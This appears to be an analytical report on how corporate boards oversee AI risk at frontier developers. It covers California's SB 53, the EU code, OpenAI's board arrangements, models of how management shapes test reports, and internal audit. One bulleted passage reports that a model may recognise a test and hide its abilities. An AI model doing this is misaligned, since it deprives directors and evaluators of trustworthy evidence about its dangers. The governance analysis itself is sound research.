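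SB 53 also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter for AI regulation elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's law also requires developers to publish frameworks, which must describe their internal governance, but directors have a right to see particular test results only if their company's framework grants it.

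The European code goes furthest in describing the board's role. It is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must assign oversight of the most serious risks to a committee of its supervisory board or another suitable independent body. The company must also make someone responsible for assuring that body that the risk controls are adequate, and give those with responsibilities the information and resources they need.

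OpenAI has assigned this oversight, for European purposes, to the board of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. That board must also see important changes to the company's framework. The framework does not name the Irish directors or state whether they are independent of management. The parent company's staff assess the risks of the models these directors oversee.

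## What the findings predict for a board overseeing AI risk

Nobody has published a study measuring what the directors of AI developers know about the systems they oversee. Research on other boards still supports some predictions, and a few scholars have begun to apply it to AI developers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), for example, starts from directors' dependence on executives for information. Each prediction depends on conditions that AI developers only partly meet, and some predictions have much better evidence than others.

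### Power to stop a release

In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who values control shares less information with directors who are more likely to take control of a decision. The model therefore predicts that a committee that can stop a release, as OpenAI's can, will learn less from management than a purely advisory one, if management can choose what to disclose and the directors have no other source of information.

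Executives at AI developers have a strong motive to keep control of releases. Schuett points out that a pause would cost a developer so much that the people involved have an incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. Directors can get information from sources other than management on some subjects more easily than on others. Outside evaluators test many released models, but models that a company uses only internally get much less scrutiny, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). Rules such as California's on employees' formal warnings also limit management's discretion.

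Gregor and Michaeli's model predicts the opposite for formal proposals. If both models are right, directors with a veto will receive detailed information about each release but hear little about matters that don't need their approval, such as doubts that arise during training. The prediction would be wrong if a company gave an advisory committee a veto and executives then volunteered more bad news, and sooner, about subjects they weren't required to report.

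Executives' use of AI may make them less willing to talk to the board. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who sometimes meets a problem he or she cannot solve. The board could help, but asking reveals a weakness and raises the risk of dismissal. An AI system gives advice privately and at almost no cost. In the model, the difficulty of a problem and the executive's knowledge are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the executive cannot solve problems whose difficulty exceeds his or her knowledge. An AI system that can handle difficulties up to 0.6 solves 0.6², or 36%, of the problems the executive cannot. The executive may prefer that chance to better advice from people who could dismiss him or her.

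Shareholders in this model respond by choosing a friendlier board, which monitors less. Giving directors AI tools as well reverses the effect only if the tools help directors more than they help executives. That seems unlikely at an AI developer, where executives can use the company's unreleased AI models.

A more hopeful article, published by Cutter in 2025, predicts that AI will make more information available to both sides and leave directors less often "in the dark". That could happen if directors can search the company's records. But a tool that summarises the board papers cannot recover a test result that management left out of them.

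### Independence without access

Adding independent directors should do little to improve oversight of AI risk as long as they find it hard to learn about the company's models. Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors helped only where information was easy to get, though this finding is disputed. The banks that American law forced to create risk committees did not become safer, which is better evidence that a new structure can leave behaviour unchanged. Neither result concerns technical hazards, so this prediction deserves less confidence than the others.

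AI developers grow fast and spend heavily on research, which are usual signs that a company is hard for outsiders to learn about. Directors' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold a year and that major releases come about every 110 days. The average large American board meets seven times a year, so at that rate it would have about two regular meetings between releases. Directors can read published reports on released models, however, so they should find these models easier to understand than ones still in training.

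The prediction would be wrong if newly independent committees with neither staff nor direct access to test results asked for further tests, or delayed releases on good grounds, as often as committees with both.

Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, goes beyond independent seats and proposes a new legal form for AI companies. Each company would have two boards, as in Germany, one for management and one for technical oversight, and would face mandatory checkpoints during development. As with other two-tier boards, the overseers may know less because they sit outside management. The checkpoints would require management to present evidence before a model was finished, but the oversight board would still depend on management for that evidence unless it could run its own tests.

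### Knowing what is in the papers

Directors of AI developers will probably know little about their company's risks beyond what their board papers contain. The evidence for this includes outside directors' well-timed share purchases before board meetings and the case of Wells Fargo, whose directors believed an incomplete count of dismissed employees for months.

This prediction assumes that directors seldom speak to the people who do the technical work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committee, that safety staff see risks before anyone else. If so, the first people to learn important facts work several levels below the executives who approve board papers. OpenAI's directors have had some contact with safety staff, so they may know more than the prediction implies, at least on subjects those employees cover.

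A researcher with access to a company's records could test this by picking twenty facts from the internal test results, ten of which also appeared in the board papers, and asking each director about all twenty. The findings predict that directors would know most of the ten facts in the board papers and very few of the others. The prediction would be wrong if they knew both sets about equally well.

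Directors may already sense the problem. Cutter's article cites a study of companies in general that found a gap between the information directors consider important and the information they receive.

### Experts and raw results

Accounting and industry knowledge helped audit committees, though the effect on irregularities depended on the members' standing. Banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before 2008. An expert should therefore help a board notice an AI hazard if they know that kind of hazard and can see the raw results, but they may not make the board more cautious.

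OpenAI's committee partly meets these conditions. Christiano works on keeping AI systems under human control and wrote that he hoped to provide expertise. His background is useful for assessing the risk that people lose control of a model, but less useful for judging whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, which a virologist could assess better.

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want state law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee of three independent directors who are experts in AI safety. They model it on the audit committee. Their proposal would guarantee some expertise, but three specialists in the same branch of AI safety could all miss a danger in another. The candidates would come from universities, AI laboratories and other companies. Many would have worked with the people they would oversee, and the evidence on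 bankers as directors suggests that directors' outside interests can matter more than their knowledge.

Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's evaluations can mislead:

- nobody may have tested for a particular ability
- a model may behave differently in real use than in the laboratory
- the people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it
- a model may be able to recognise a test and hide what it can do

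Raw results help most when the testers' hopes have biased the summary. Suppose directors read in the board papers that a model failed 90 of 100 hacking tasks, but only the logs show that the test software crashed during 70 of those failures. The model therefore solved 10 of the 30 tasks that ran properly, a third instead of a tenth. A director with the right training could see this in the logs. The logs would not reveal a test that nobody ran, though a good expert might ask why it was missing.

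Gomez and colleagues conclude that auditors give better assurance when they can see technical material such as logs and code. But people could leak or steal detailed results, so the researchers suggest different levels of access for different people, secure rooms for viewing documents, and time limits. A board could apply the same rules to its own experts.

If experts who read only summaries raised as many sound objections as comparable experts who read the logs, raw results would matter less than predicted.

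### Who chooses the tests

Whoever chooses the evaluations can shape the board's decision even if everything in the report is true. This prediction comes from the models of report design. In practice, Silicon Valley Bank's management lowered a measured risk by changing an assumption. The prediction applies where management selects the tests and directors cannot easily commission others. This is largely the case at AI developers, although some also let outside organisations test their models.

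Suppose the 100 proposals in the earlier report-design example are releases of AI models, and that a release is good if its benefits outweigh its harms. Management's test passes all 30 good releases and 30 of the 70 bad ones. The board approves these 60 because each is as likely to be good as bad.

Now an independent evaluator tests every release as well. This test flags 80% of bad releases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If management keeps its report as it was, the results are:

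| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases that pass management's test | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Of these, the evaluator flags | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| The board approves the rest | 27 | 6 | 33 |

Of the 33 releases without a flag, 27 are good, so the board approves all 33. Only 3 of the 27 flagged releases are good, so it rejects all 27. The number of bad releases falls from 30 to 6, but the board also rejects 3 good ones.

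But management knows the independent test is coming and can redesign its own report. Its best choice is to grade each release "strong" or "borderline", so that the board approves strong releases even if the evaluator flags them, and borderline releases only if the evaluator does not flag them.

Each grade can include only so many bad releases before the board stops approving. For the board to accept a flagged release with a strong grade, at least half of such releases must be good:

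0.1 × good ≥ 0.8 × bad

So there can be at most one bad release for every eight good ones. For the board to accept an unflagged release with a borderline grade, the condition is

0.9 × good ≥ 0.2 × bad

which allows up to 4.5 bad releases for each good one. Management gives the strong grade to s good releases and the borderline grade to the other 30 − s. It wins the most approvals by filling both grades to these limits, which uses up all 70 bad releases when

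s/8 + 4.5 × (30 − s) = 70

This gives s ≈ 14.9. The numbers are averages, so they include fractions:

| Grade | Good | Bad | What the board approves | Good releases approved | Bad releases approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 14.9 | 1.9 | All | 14.9 | 1.9 |
| Borderline | 15.1 | 68.1 | Only those without a flag | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | | 28.5 | 15.5 |

The board now approves about 44 releases, of which a little over 15 are bad. That is half as many bad releases as before the independent test, but more than twice as many as when management left its report unchanged. Management has not lied, and the directors know exactly what each grade means.

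The redesigned report is worthless to the directors. If a good release helps them as much as a bad one hurts them, they come out ahead by 28.5 − 15.5 = 13. They would do equally well with the independent test alone, approving 27 good releases and 14 bad ones. If management had kept its old report, the directors would have come out ahead by 27 − 6 = 21. They therefore have reason to make management settle its tests in advance and justify any later change.

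The outcome also depends on whether management sees the evaluator's results before it designs its report. If it does, it knows the board will approve the 41 unflagged releases (27 good and 14 bad) without further evidence, so it needs a report only for the 59 flagged ones. It can design one that passes the 3 good releases in the flagged group and 3 of the bad ones. The board then approves 47 releases, 17 of them bad.

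The example makes several strong assumptions. Management wants every release approved, can sort good releases from bad as finely as it likes, and must report its results truthfully. Except in the last variation, it knows how accurate the evaluator is but not what the evaluator found. The two tests make their mistakes independently, which may be the least realistic assumption. An evaluator who reuses the developer's test questions will tend to miss the same dangers, and so catch fewer of the bad releases that pass management's test. The directors weigh good and bad releases equally. If a bad release could do enormous harm, they should require far better than even odds that a release is good before approving it, and management would have to produce a more accurate report to win approval.

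Researchers could check the prediction by comparing a company's reports from before and after it brought in an outside evaluator. If the company's choice of tests and its grading did not change, the figures of 33 approvals and 6 bad releases would be the better guide. The prediction would be wrong if directors made the same decisions no matter who chose the tests.

### An audit team that reports to the board

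Schuett's remedy is an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to senior management. A risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable the risk officer's methods are. At an AI developer, the team could attend meetings where staff discuss test results, check whether the company follows its own safety rules, and receive complaints from employees.

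Gomez and colleagues work out what such a team could examine. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date as users find new ways around the safeguards. Checks on security, monitoring and how the company makes decisions stay valid for longer. They wrote in December 2025 that they had found little evidence of anyone independently checking how AI developers governed themselves, rather than testing particular models.

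Banks' experience with compulsory risk officers is a reason for caution. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) also recommends internal audit, but acknowledges complaints from other industries that auditors step in too late or side with management. Schuett also warns that senior management can capture the audit team.

The findings therefore predict that an audit team will change what directors hear only if it can see raw results and executives do not control its members' pay and careers. Paying auditors in shares is a further difficulty at AI developers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that employees and business partners who stand to gain from a company's future profits will push it away from its social mission. An auditor whose savings depend on the next release has a similar reason to be easily satisfied. Independent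 hiring and pay would matter less than the bank evidence suggests if auditors whom executives hired and paid in shares brought directors as much unwelcome news as auditors without those ties.

### Why the findings may not transfer

Most of the statistical studies measured profit, share prices or the quality of accounts. A director who improves a company's profits may be no better than others at deciding whether to delay a profitable release. A finance chief can gather sales figures from the whole company, but evidence about a model's dangerous abilities may be held by a small research team, so a board that is well informed about the business could still be badly informed about its hazards.

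The economic models also assume that directors work for shareholders, while some AI boards owe duties to a mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the people who defend such a mission guardians. They know of only three companies where guardians have had the power to override investors whose interests conflict sharply with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, objected and in 2022 gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently. The directors' decision had harmed investors and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

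Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman, after which most of the directors departed and several safety-minded researchers left to found possible competitors. They blame weak accountability and poor incentives, not lack of information. Investors cannot replace the guardians, and nobody can pay the guardians for success because nobody can measure it. At Anthropic, a large majority of shareholders can remove the trustees' powers, which protects investors but weakens the trustees.

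This is a useful challenge to the whole approach, because even a well-informed guardian could act badly. But it generalises from only two failures, and OpenAI's former directors complained specifically that they lacked reliable information. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same events, that guardians will do too little because employees and partners can overpower them.

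A company's mission could make its executives more or less candid with the board. If they want growth and the directors want caution, their aims differ more than at an ordinary company, and Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that the executives will tell the board less. If they share the directors' fears about AI, they have less to hide. Nobody has measured which is more common.

Disasters are also rare, and there are few AI developers. Suppose ten developers each make three major releases in a year and none causes a disaster. That would be little evidence that the releases were safe. Even if each carried a 9.5% risk of disaster, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the thirty caused one. Researchers would learn more by studying frequent events, for example by measuring how many days pass between a worrying test result and the directors hearing of it. But they would need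 the companies' cooperation, since AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

The hardest problem may be that management itself doesn't know what its models can do. In Adams and Ferreira's theory, the chief executive learns the facts and then decides whether to share them. But Schuett notes that new abilities can appear without warning during training, and that developers discover some of them long after release. Forecasts are also uncertain. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI may be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and his own estimate ranges from several months to several years.

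If executives know little more than the directors, candour will do less good than the models suggest. A chief executive could pass on every result honestly and the board could still approve a dangerous model. Such a small gap in knowledge would also weaken Harris and Raviv's argument for leaving decisions to insiders and strengthen Baldenius and colleagues' argument for directors who disagree with the chief executive.

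Gregor and Michaeli acknowledge that, in practice, management may be unable to make its report precise enough to satisfy the directors, who might then look for information themselves. For an AI developer's board, that could mean paying for research into better tests, since the tests it needs may not exist yet.
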